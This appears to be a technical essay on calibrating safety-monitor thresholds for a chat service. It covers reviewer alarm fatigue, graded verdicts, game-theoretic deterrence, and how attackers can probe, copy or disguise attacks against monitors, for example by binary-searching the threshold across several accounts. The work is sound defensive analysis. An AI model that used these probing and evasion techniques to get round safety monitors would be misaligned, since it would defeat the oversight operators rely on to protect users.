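| Pass or review | Yes or no, cut at 1% | 49 | about 52,600 |
| Pass or block | Score, or yes or no cut at 1% | 49 | about 63,400 |
| Pass or block | Yes or no, cut at 0.1% | 0 | 100,000 |

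In the last row, so few flags are real at the 0.1% cut that software that blocked every flagged conversation would do more harm than software that ignored the flags. A verdict that suits a team of reviewers is therefore useless to a system that can only block, but the score would serve both.

The table also shows that the 90% grade hardly matters on this service. Only about one harmful conversation a day and one harmless conversation every 17 days score above 5.30. Blocking them automatically saves less than one unit a day compared with sending them to review. An operator could reasonably leave that grade out until the monitor becomes more accurate.

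### How people answer alarms that are usually false

With the cut at 0.1%, reviewers see about 150 false flags for every real one, and the calculation assumes that they read every flag carefully. Decades of research on alarms suggest that they might not, because people who have heard many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

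In work published from the 1990s onward, James Bliss and colleagues described two common patterns. Some people answer nearly every alarm or nearly none. Others answer about the same share of alarms as they expect to be real, a habit known as probability matching. When most alarms are real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, matching does worse than answering every alarm. For example, if 70% of alarms are real, someone who answers all of them is right 70% of the time, while someone who answers a random 70% is right 58% of the time.

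*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found that how people respond to alarms depends on how reliable the alarms are. Only 8% of participants answered practically all alarms when half were real, compared with 90% when nine in ten were real. When fewer than four in ten were real, many more people ignored almost every alarm. The share of real alarms is usually far lower than that for monitors that look for rare harms.

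Inattentive review could cancel the benefit of a low threshold. If reviewers overlooked 40% of the harmful conversations in the queue of 11,700, they would catch 46 a day. A team that carefully read only the 1,000 or so conversations scoring above 3.09 would catch as many.

Graded alarms are one proposed remedy, which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Operators did a tracking task while judging whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal". A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The graded display could help people divide their attention between the two tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load. But the experiment had only four participants, and the graded display had an advantage only when the workload was high.

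A larger experiment at the Technical University of Berlin put 60 people in charge of a simulated chemical plant. They repaired faulty containers with the help of an alarm while also ordering supplies. Half had a single red alarm, and the other half had the same alerts divided into amber warnings and red alarms. Across 100 containers, there were 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, 14 of which were real. When they had no way to check an alert, people with the single alarm acted on about two thirds of alerts. People with two grades acted on 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the amber warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions.

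The gain in accuracy disappeared when participants could inspect a container by clicking a button. People with the single alarm then checked 92% of their alerts, and both groups made equally few mistakes. Grades still saved effort, because people who had them repaired 63% of the red-alarm containers without checking first, and they also did better at the ordering task. Reviewing a conversation is much like checking a container, which suggests that grades would mainly save reviewers' time, provided reviewers read what the monitor flags.

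A later experiment from the same laboratory seems to favour a plain yes or no. Sixty students each used one of four alarms, with no way to check whether its warnings were correct. Two were yes-or-no alarms, a lenient one that was right 43% of the time and a strict one that was right 69% of the time. The other two had three and four levels. The strict alarm gave the best results. Its users missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more, because they all responded when it went off. Of the 14 students with the four-level alarm, 10 ignored most of the lowest warnings and half treated the next level as a full alarm, so many were in effect using it as a strict yes-or-no alarm.

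The payoffs explain much of this. Students lost two points for either kind of mistake, so repairing a container made sense only if it was probably faulty. The lenient alarm was right 43% of the time, so students did best to ignore it. Only the strict alarm's threshold suited repair, the one response students had. The experiment is therefore better evidence for matching the threshold to the response than for yes-or-no verdicts in general. Faults were also very common, at 30% of containers. On the chat service, an alarm strict enough to be right 69% of the time would catch about 6 of the 100 harmful conversations.

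Grades don't always help. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from graded alerts about nearby aircraft, but their grades reflected the distance between planes, not the chance that an alert was real.

### Advice or a probability?

Weather forecasters have long had to choose between telling people what to do and telling them the odds. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) tested both on students playing road maintenance managers. On each of 120 winter nights, they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The best rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a temperature forecast. Some students also saw the probability of freezing, some saw that probability as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"),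 and some saw a recommendation calculated from the 17% rule.

LeClerc analysed 284 students' results. Among those who began with the more accurate forecasts, the average decision fell short of the best possible one by about $330 with the temperature alone, $293 with advice, $223 with a probability and $205 with a frequency. Advice wasn't significantly better than no advice, although anyone who followed it would have made the best choice every night. On average, people followed it for three nights before giving up. Most of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, as they should be when a miss costs six times as much as a precaution.

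A second experiment in the journal article *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), with 354 students in the analysis, compared two ways of making people take the advice more seriously. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best threshold for salting was 20%. Recommending salting only at 30% or more, which would produce fewer false alarms, made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and showing the probability next to the advice reduced the average shortfall from about $130 a night to $71, and people followed the advice more often.

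It was a fairly weak test of raising the threshold. The higher threshold reduced false recommendations from 29 to 18 over 60 nights, but the share of recommendations that were false fell only from 64% to 60%, so students may barely have noticed the change.

In the first experiment, when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, people who saw it as a probability salted less often than people who saw only the temperature. The students who described using a probability cutoff put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the best value. Only 2 of the 155 students who had seen a probability or a frequency mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. This drawback of probabilities matters a great deal for safety monitors, because people who think 20% is too low to act on will probably find it absurd to act on 0.1%.

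*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) helps explain when advice fails. In the experiment, 240 students played 100 rounds, choosing each time whether to pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the other half. Since the chance of a loss averaged 50%, the obvious default was to pay when the cost was low and take the risk when it was high. The table shows how often students made the better choice, with the high-cost group first.

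| Best choice that round | Probability only | Recommendation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the default | 81%, 78% | 86%, 87% | 83%, 83% |
| Depart from the default | 88%, 94% | 62%, 68% | 82%, 91% |

Advice worked slightly better when it matched what people would have done anyway, and much worse when it didn't. False alarms made people less willing to depart from the default under every format, especially when they saw only a recommendation. In a follow-up study, explaining how the recommendations were calculated made little difference.

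Reviewers let conversations pass by default, so acting on a flag means departing from the default, which is what advice alone is worst at getting people to do. Unlike these students, reviewers have an employer who can require them to read every flag. That requirement can make them open a conversation, but it's less clear that it can make them read it carefully. Showing both the required response and the probability therefore seems safer.

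### Readers with evidence of their own

Two recent experiments gave people probabilities from an AI model and support nearly opposite conclusions about simplifying them. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse loan applications. Some saw a model's risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above or below a cut of 30%, 50% or 70%. Correct approvals and refusals earned the same bonus, so the best cut for someone relying on the model alone was 50%. Specialists who saw a yes or no at 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the score, and about 7% faster. Specialists did worse with the 30% and 70% cuts than with the 50% cut. Given a choice, over half of the participants preferred a yes or no, or no AI help, to the full score.

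Simplifying the score helps here because it groups cases people get wrong with cases they get right. Suppose a specialist approves applicants whom the model rates far above the cutoff for approval, but wrongly refuses those it rates just above it. If the specialist sees only the label "above the cutoff" for both groups, they are more likely to approve them all.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were almost as accurate with a simplified AI score as with the full one. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, using a calibrated probability from GPT-4o and a link to a Google search. They were right 73.5% of the time. From these results the researchers predicted 73.2% accuracy if people saw only one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%), and 67.3% with no AI help. In a second stage with new participants,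 three grades did about as well as the full score, as predicted, and both were clearly better than no AI help. The grades appeared as probabilities, so the experiment shows that rounding does little harm, but it didn't test labels such as "red" or "high risk".

The main difference between the experiments is probably what people could add to the AI's estimate. In the loan experiment, the applications contained nothing useful that the model's score didn't already reflect, so departing from its advice was usually a mistake. The fact-checkers could look things up. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI, but they trusted their own judgement too much. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its probability was 50%.

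Agarwal and colleagues found that the score was more useful for choosing which cases to send to people than for showing to them. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sending people the rest raised accuracy to a predicted 75.1%. Accuracy was still 74.8% if people didn't see the AI's probability for the cases they were sent.

On the chat service, the score is useful mainly to a reader who has other evidence. Suppose one conversation has a 0.05% chance of being harmful and another has a 0.002% chance, so both fall below 0.1% and are graded "pass". Suppose also that both accounts have earlier warnings, and that such warnings are ten times as common on accounts behind harmful conversations as on others with the same score. The probabilities rise to about 0.5% and 0.02%, and only the first conversation needs a review. A reader who saw only the grade would review neither, because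 the average conversation graded "pass" has about a 0.002% chance of being harmful, and ten times that is still too low for a review.

If the earlier warnings are in a database, the simplest solution is to include them in the score before applying the cutoffs, and three grades are then enough again. Software that combines several monitors, or passes suspicious items from a cheap monitor to a better one, should also get the full score, since a program can apply a 0.1% cutoff that a person might reject as absurd. The case for showing people the score is strongest when they have evidence that is hard to give to the software, such as a phone call with the customer.

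### Who sets the cut

Whoever sets the cutoff that turns the score into a yes or no also decides how many harmful conversations go unread. If the monitor's developers set it, they have to guess the costs faced by every team that will use the verdict. If each reviewer sets it, the cutoff varies from person to person. The cutoffs that LeClerc's students reported had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, even though they all faced the same costs.

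Different groups may also disagree about where the threshold belongs. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how users, AI systems and professional moderators judged the same uncivil comments. The three groups disagreed most about certain categories, especially hate speech, and Barnoy concludes that they apply different thresholds and aren't interchangeable. An operator that lets each group use its own threshold will treat similar comments differently depending on which group sees them.

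Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest using some of this variation. They estimate that about 45% of their loan specialists would do better with a cutoff other than 50%, and that giving each specialist a personal cutoff would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. Personal cutoffs may be worthwhile for loans, but on a misuse team, two reviewers could see different verdicts on the same conversation, which would be hard to explain to a customer who had lost an account.

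A single written threshold makes somebody answerable for the number of misses and lets an auditor check that reviewers read everything above it. The operator can keep both advantages without discarding the score by setting the thresholds centrally, showing reviewers the required response with the probability beside it, and storing every conversation's exact score. If last month's threshold was 3.09, the operator can then count how many more conversations a threshold of 2.27 would have flagged, which is impossible if the records contain only a yes or no.

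## What can an attacker learn from the monitor's answers?

Attackers can learn about a monitor by seeing whether a message goes through, a warning appears, or an account closes. They can send probes to collect more of these answers. An operator can keep every exact score in its own records without helping attackers, who never see those records.

Suppose an attacker can phrase a harmful request in 100 ways, from level 1 (barely suspicious) to level 100 (blatant). The monitor flags every version at or above a fixed threshold, or possibly none. More blatant versions work better, so the attacker wants to find the threshold and stay just below it.

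If the service replies with both the score and the threshold, an attacker can learn the threshold from one probe, which can be mild enough to avoid being flagged. A score alone still shows whether a rewording looked more or less suspicious, even when both versions pass. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML returned precise confidence values along with their classifiers' labels, and its most successful attacks relied on those values. For example, a logistic regression's log-odds are a weighted sum of n features plus a constant, so exact scores for n + 1 suitably different inputs give an attacker enough equations to solve for every weight.

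If the monitor answers only yes or no, the attacker can probe the middle of the scale, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. Seven answers have 128 possible combinations, enough to distinguish all 101 possible thresholds, so seven probes always find the right one. Hiding the score therefore raises the work from one probe to seven. It helps more when the attacker has many things to vary. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that attacks on image classifiers that use only the final label can take tens of thousands of very similar queries.

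### When every flag costs an account

The seven-probe search works only if the attacker can keep probing after a flag. If the operator closes an account at its first flag, an attacker with one account has to start at level 1 and go up one level at a time, because a flag after a skipped level would leave the exact threshold unknown. That can take 100 probes.

With two accounts, the attacker can use the first to take big steps, probing level 14, then 27, then 39, with each step one level shorter than the last. After the first flag, the second account climbs one level at a time from the last level that passed. This takes at most 14 probes. It is the same problem as a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have only a few eggs to break. With e accounts and q probes, the number of levels an attacker can search is

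C(q,1) + C(q,2) + … + C(q,e),

where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the q probes draw flags. Two accounts and 14 probes cover 14 + 91 = 105 levels, while 13 probes cover only 91.

| Accounts the attacker can lose | Most probes needed | Highest total cost, if a flag costs as much as 1,000 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 7 | 5,007 |
| 4 | 8 | 4,008 |
| 3 | 9 | 3,009 |
| 2 | 14 | 2,014 |
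| 1 | 100 | 1,100 |

(The top row assumes that the attacker uses only five. An attacker who wants to go on using the service afterwards also needs a spare account, because the last flag may close the last one.)

The penalty for a flag can therefore matter more than hiding the score. But the penalty is effective only if a pass reveals nothing except that the item passed. An attacker who can see scores learns from every pass and may never need to risk a flag, so an operator that penalizes users for flags has an extra reason to hide scores from outsiders.

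The last column of the table uses a cost model from Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*:

cost = all probes × c₀ + flagged probes × c_flagged

They estimated from platforms' published rules that a flagged probe hurts an attacker roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Meta, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, yet let users upload 1,000 photos to a single album. By that estimate, the slow climb hurts the attacker least of all the searches in the table, although it takes the most probes.

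Most published attacks ignored this difference, and typically at least half of their probes drew flags. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that attacks designed to limit flags could draw 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, usually by sending more unflagged probes. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that these attacks still drew up to a few hundred flags, more than enough to alert a defender.

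### Delayed answers and silence

Suppose the operator closes accounts only at midnight and doesn't say which message was responsible. The attacker then learns only once a day, for each account, whether that account's most suspicious message reached the threshold. The one-account climb takes up to 100 days. An attacker with ten fresh accounts a day can still finish in two days, by testing ten widely spaced levels on the first day and the levels inside the gap that contains the threshold on the second.

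This example depends on the midnight notice being vague. If it listed the flagged messages, an attacker could send all 100 versions from one account on the first day and learn the threshold that night.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, calculated how much delaying account closures limits what an attacker learns. Their defence closes accounts that send an image classifier too many similar images. If accounts close at once, an attacker can learn about 5.6 bits about the detector from each account lost. If each closure waits until the account's number of queries reaches the next power of two, and nobody sends more than 2²⁰ queries, an account can close at only 21 different points, which reveal at most 4.4 bits. But the wait can also double the number of queries an attacker gets from each account, so a direct attack might need only half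 as many accounts. That seems a large drawback for withholding about one bit per account.

The operator could also hide the monitor's answer by letting the flagged message through and quietly sending it to a reviewer, so that the attacker learns nothing from the flag itself. This works when the operator wants to gather evidence and a single message does little damage. It doesn't work for a request whose answer is dangerous, because the only way to prevent that harm is to refuse, and the attacker can see a refusal. Mail providers have a similar problem, because an attacker can open a mailbox, send messages to it and see which ones land in the spam folder.

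### Copying the whole monitor

Real attackers can change many features of a message at once and don't know how much each one counts, so they rarely have a neat scale of 100 versions. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many yes-or-no answers such an attacker needs to find the unflagged message closest to the one they most want to send. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, the number grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the best message as they like. If the features are either present or absent, as words are in many spam filters, the attacker can find an unflagged message that needs at most twice as many changes as necessary.

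Their result assumes an attacker who knows which features the classifier uses and how much each change would make a message less useful to them, can submit any combination of features, and starts with one flagged and one unflagged example. It also doesn't hold for every classifier. If a classifier flags everything except two particular messages, an attacker who knows only the less useful one would need a lucky guess or an exponentially long search to find the other. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues extended the positive result to classifiers in which either the flagged or the unflagged items form a convex region, and showed that an attacker can find a nearly ideal message without working out the whole boundary.

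Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved something more general: if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can efficiently learn to copy it. The proof is short. The defender picked the classifier from some family of models, using an algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal member of that family from a reasonable number of examples. The attacker collects items together with the monitor's verdicts on them and runs the same algorithm. Some member of the family fits those verdicts perfectly, namely the monitor itself, so the algorithm will find a close match. Vorobeychik and Li tested this on two kinds of spam filter, and copying worked better against the more effective kind. (They also show that switching at random between different classifiers leaves the copy with some error.)

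The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the family of models and sees verdicts on items from the same distribution as the defender's. It also guarantees only a small average error, which means little when flags are rare. With a threshold of 3.09, the chat service's monitor flags about 0.1% of conversations, so a copy that never flagged anything would agree with it 99.9% of the time and be useless to an attacker. An attacker watching ordinary traffic would need about 100,000 verdicts to see 100 flags. Attackers who choose their own probes can do much better, but neither theorem accounts for the consequences of being flagged.

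Researchers can now rebuild small neural networks from labels alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, reconstructed image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. They assumed that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any numbers as input. Language models are far larger, and a chat user can submit only text. The same researchers had shown in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that a step in this kind of reconstruction can become exponentially harder as networks get deeper, and proposed a way around it.

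### Spotting the search

When a flag carries a heavy penalty, attackers are pushed towards long series of unflagged probes, and an operator can look for those series. Chen and colleagues built a defence that stores each user's past images and compares every new one with the 50 most similar. If the average distance falls below a cutoff, the defence treats the series as an attack and closes the account. They set the cutoff so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it.

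Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered an average of 288 detections per success and the other 6,377, so an attacker would have needed about that many accounts. The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues could design against their own defence triggered 97 detections. If the service remembered queries for 100 hours, an attacker would have to spend more than a year waiting to avoid all 97.

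This kind of detector is also a monitor with a threshold, so it has the same problem with false alarms. Frames from a security camera are also very similar to one another, so Lee and colleagues added a second check, which looks at how the classifier's outputs change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, which leaves a pattern that camera footage lacks. Their method caught every attack series in their tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 42% for an earlier method. If only 1 series in 10,000 were an attack, a 6% false alarm rate would mean that about 0.2% of the flagged series were real attacks.

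Attackers can also spread a search over several accounts, which defeats any check applied to one account at a time. Blacklight, a detector that compares queries from all users, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). Lee and colleagues nevertheless found a way to evade it. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries in a graph to find searches that run for a long time among other traffic. It uses quick statistics to pick out suspicious graphs and a slower classifier to check them.

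Rate limits are simpler, and they work best against attacks that need many probes. One of the two standard attacks on Chen and colleagues' classifier used about 14,700 queries. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch that attack to about five months, but it wouldn't slow the seven-probe search.

### Borrowing from machine learning competitions

Organisers of machine learning competitions have a similar problem. Entrants submit predictions for a test set whose answers are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows how well they did. Entrants who submit many times and adjust to the scores can fit the hidden answers without getting better at the task. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, limited how often people could submit and rounded the scores slightly.

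Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that rounding isn't enough, because many slightly informative answers add up. With n hidden examples and k submissions, an entrant can push the leaderboard's error up to the order of √(k/n), even if the organiser rounds scores to the nearest 1/√n. Their alternative, the Ladder, works like this:

1. Keep the entrant's best published error rate so far, R.
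2. Measure the new submission's error rate on the hidden examples.
3. If it is lower than R by more than a fixed step η, publish it, rounded to a multiple of η, as the new R.
4. Otherwise publish the old R again.

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the published best score can improve only about 1/η times, where η is the step size. After every other submission, the entrant sees the previous score again. With a suitable step, the published best score after k submissions is very likely to be within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true one, ignoring constants, where n is the number of test examples. Going from 100 submissions to 1,000 more than triples the error bound for rounding but raises the Ladder's by less than 15%.

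Honest entrants lose little under the Ladder. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition through a version that sets its step size automatically, the top ten barely changed. The simplest way to run the Ladder is to keep a separate R for each team, which assumes that nobody enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds.

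*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that protects hidden data by adding noise. An analyst with a training set asks for the average of some quantity, such as a model's error rate. The algorithm calculates this average on both the training set and the hidden set. If the two differ by less than a threshold T plus some random noise, it returns the training average, which the analyst could already calculate. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden average with noise added, draws new noise for the threshold, and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

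For m questions, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided the hidden set has on the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

examples. The first factor is what m questions would need even if the analyst had fixed them all in advance. Letting the analyst adapt costs roughly another factor of √B. The number of questions can therefore be enormous as long as few of them draw an informative answer.

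A companion algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and stops after B yeses. To prove its guarantee, Dwork and colleagues count the sequences of answers the analyst could see. This count equals the sum from the search with a limited number of accounts, plus one for the case with no yeses. Capping the yeses, which are the revealing answers, therefore limits an analyst in the same way that having few accounts limits an attacker.

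These methods don't carry over directly to a live monitor. A leaderboard can safely repeat an old score, but a monitor that repeated an old "pass" would let an attack through. The guarantees are also about averages, while an attacker may need only one message that works. The methods are better suited to a test service where customers or outside researchers measure a monitor's accuracy, since the operator can choose how much each answer reveals.

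### What honest users lose

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) notes that a model becomes less useful when its answers contain less information. For a safety monitor, most of that loss affects innocent people. At a threshold of 3.09, about 95% of the people the chat service flags did nothing wrong. If the service blocks them without giving a reason, they can't tell which sentence triggered the flag and have little to say in an appeal.

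Flags also mostly harm honest users. If one flag closed an account, someone who had 100 harmless conversations a month would have nearly a 10% chance of losing their account each month, which few services could accept. A rule like Meta's, with no restriction until the seventh violation, would harm honest users much less. But an attacker could then run the whole seven-probe search from one account, because the search need not draw more than five flags.

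A reasonable compromise may be to give little detail in automatic answers and more when someone appeals to a human reviewer. Honest users rarely need many explanations, but an attacker would have to file an appeal for each one.

### Attackers who already have a copy

None of these defences affects an attacker who can run their own copy of the monitor. Anyone can download guard models such as Llama Guard and Prompt-Guard-2. If a service uses one of them unchanged, an attacker can get exact scores for as many versions of a message as they like, without the operator seeing any of these tests. The attacker still doesn't know the service's threshold, but can try to push the score so low that any plausible threshold would let the message pass.

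An attacker doesn't always need an exact copy of the monitor, because attacks developed against one classifier often work on another trained for the same task. Chen and colleagues say their detector can't catch such attacks, since there is no series of queries to find. They suggest also training the classifier on attacks built against other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of the strongest such attack from 74% to 14%, but raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

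## How does the best threshold move when attackers respond to it?

The cost rule put the chat service's threshold at 2.27, on the assumption that the same 100 attackers would turn up tomorrow with the same scores. Attackers who know the threshold might instead give up, disguise the attack so that it scores lower, or settle for a weaker attack that looks less suspicious. The best threshold can move up or down depending on which of these they do.

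### Attackers who give up

Suppose an attack is worth r to the attacker if it gets through and costs the attacker p if the monitor catches it, perhaps because the company closes the account. With a detection rate of D, an attack is worth (1 − D) × r − D × p on average. A rational attacker has no reason to try when this is zero or less, which happens when

D ≥ r / (r + p).

The table shows what this means for the chat service if a successful attack is worth 1.

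| Penalty for being caught | Detection rate that deters | Threshold | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 4.28 | about 9 |
| 3 | 25% | 3.67 | about 120 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.00 | about 1,350 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 2.16 | about 15,500 |

If every attacker faces a penalty of 3, the cost rule's threshold of 2.27 deters them all, but a threshold of 3.67 would too, with about a hundredth of the false flags. If the penalty is only 0.25, a threshold of 2.27 catches 77% of attacks, just short of the 80% needed to deter attackers, so all 100 still attack. Counting a miss as 1,000 false flags, as before, the daily loss is about 34,900. Lowering the threshold to 2.16 would add about 3,800 false flags but stop every attack, which would cut the loss to 15,500.

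Deterrence isn't always worth its cost. To deter attackers when the penalty is below about 0.13, the monitor would have to catch more than 88% of attacks, and the false flags alone would cost more than 34,900.

The table also assumes that the company punishes every attacker it flags. If reviewers missed 40% of the harmful conversations they read, the monitor would have to flag 42% of attacks for the company to punish 25% of attackers. For a penalty of 3, that would lower the threshold from 3.67 to 3.21 and raise false flags from 120 to about 660.

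A threshold that deters every attacker has a precision of zero, because no harmful conversations are left to flag. A manager who judged the monitor by its precision might well conclude that it was useless and raise the threshold, and the attackers would then come back.

Some attackers who give up on one target move to another. Laszka and colleagues model an attacker who chooses among several computer systems. They prove that when the thresholds are optimal, every system is part of at least one of the attacker's best options. If a system weren't, the defender could raise its threshold and get fewer false alarms without attracting an attack. In their numerical examples, choosing all the thresholds together worked better than choosing the best one for each system separately.

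### The inspection game

An operator that keeps updating its estimate of the base rate can't hold a deterrent threshold for long. Once attacks stop, the cost rule leads it to flag less, and attacking becomes worthwhile again. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) uses a textbook version with a firm and a worker. Working costs the worker g in effort, an inspection costs the firm h, and the firm pays a wage w unless it catches the worker shirking.

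If neither side can commit, the only equilibrium is for the firm to inspect with probability g/w and the worker to shirk with probability h/w. With a wage (w) of 100, an effort cost (g) of 20 and an inspection cost (h) of 10, the firm inspects 20% of the time and the worker shirks 10% of the time. If the effort cost doubles, the firm inspects 40% of the time, but the worker still shirks 10% of the time. The shirking rate stays the same because it depends on the firm's payoffs, not the worker's. The firm is willing to randomize only if the expected saving from an inspection equals its cost, and a 10% chance of saving the wage of 100 equals the inspection cost of 10.

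The chat service behaves similarly. With a penalty of 3, attackers are indifferent between attacking and giving up when the threshold is 3.67. The cost rule gives that threshold only if there are about 1.5 attacks a day, so the equilibrium has that threshold and that attack rate. If a miss were ten times as bad for the operator, the threshold would be the same, but there would be only about 0.15 attacks a day. Unlike in the worker's game, the attackers' payoffs matter too, because they determine the operator's point on the ROC curve. With a penalty of 1, the equilibrium threshold is 3 and there are about 11 attacks a day.

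Commitment stops these remaining attacks. If a firm commits to inspecting slightly more often than g/w, its worker never shirks. Likewise, a chat operator that commits to a threshold just below 3.67 loses about 120 a day, compared with about 1,220 in the equilibrium without commitment. The benefit is larger with a penalty of 0.25. Without commitment, the threshold stays at 2.27 and all 100 attackers keep attacking, but committing to 2.16 stops them.

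### Is game theory necessary?

*Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compares firms that allow for this response with firms that don't. In its model, a firm chooses a point on its fraud detector's ROC curve and decides how often to investigate flagged and unflagged users. A user gains μ from undetected fraud and pays a penalty β if the firm discovers it. When the firm moves first, it should set the detection rate to μ/β and investigate every flagged user and nobody else. This rate matches r/(r + p), since a fraudster who is caught ends up with μ − β.

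They found that firms usually have lower costs with game theory than with decision theory, which treats the amount of fraud as fixed. Decision theory often makes the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The threshold of 2.27, for example, was too sensitive for a penalty of 3 and not sensitive enough for a penalty of 0.25. But if both sides choose at the same time and the two methods recommend similar settings, decision theory costs the same or less. This is probably because a firm that ignores its opponent is in effect committed to its setting. For example, a chat operator that kept its threshold at 3.6 because of an old estimate of the base rate would deter everyone facing a penalty of 3, at a cost of about 160 a day instead of 1,220.

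The two methods also need different data. Game theory requires the gains and penalties of individual users, which Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concede are difficult to estimate. Decision theory requires only the probability of fraud, which is easier to obtain. But a firm measures that probability under its current threshold, and the estimate may be wrong for any other threshold.

Van Binsbergen and Marx reply that decision analysis can include the opponent as well. The firm can treat the user's behaviour as a chance event whose probability depends on what the firm does. They prove that if the firm moves first and the user has a single best response to each of its choices, the two methods give the same answer. For a monitor, this means replacing the fixed base rate π in the cost formula with one that depends on the threshold t:

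π(t) × (1 − D(t)) × C_FN + (1 − π(t)) × F(t) × C_FP,

where D(t) and F(t) are the detection and false positive rates at that threshold. The reply seems right for an operator that can commit, and it turns the dispute into one about how to estimate π(t).

It works less well when neither side moves first. If the firm expects the worker to shirk with probability above h/w, it should always inspect. But a worker who expects constant inspection never shirks, and then the firm has no reason to inspect. Van Binsbergen and Marx accept that an analyst who alternates between the two points of view may never reach an answer.

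They also correct a detail in the original solution, where the firm set detection slightly above μ/β so that users would strictly prefer honesty. No such setting is optimal, because the firm could always save a little by moving closer to μ/β. In the true equilibrium, users are exactly indifferent and choose to be honest. A real operator should aim somewhat above the minimum, since indifferent users may not choose honesty in practice.

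### Attackers who disguise the attack

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects can change how they look, at a cost. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a college that favours applicants whose parents own many books, which leads parents to fill their attics with unread ones. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. A second player, Contestant, knows the classifier and changes the input only if the cost of doing so is less than the value of being accepted.

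For one family of cost functions, called separable, Jury's best classifier is a cutoff set high enough to allow for the largest change Contestant is willing to make. If applicants are willing to buy up to 50 books, a college that wants families who started with 100 books should set its cutoff at 150. Outside this family, even approximating the best classifier can be computationally intractable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they imply that for any two inputs, changing one into the other has zero cost in at least one direction.

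Suppose that attackers on the chat service can lower their scores by up to 0.5 without losing anything they care about. If the threshold stays at 2.33, detection falls from 75% to 57%. To keep detection at 75%, the operator has to lower the threshold by 0.5, to 1.83, which raises false flags from about 10,000 to 34,000 a day. The scores between 1.83 and 2.33 form a safety margin, a method Anthropic has used on Claude Fable 5.

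But keeping the detection rate constant isn't necessarily sensible. To minimise its total loss, the operator should lower its threshold only from 2.27 to 2.17. Detection still falls from 77% to 63%, and the daily loss rises from 34,900 to about 52,100. The loss would be 59,000 at a threshold of 1.83, and 52,500 if the threshold stayed at 2.27. In this example, moving the threshold recovers almost none of the large loss that the disguise adds. The operator would gain more from a monitor that is harder to fool.

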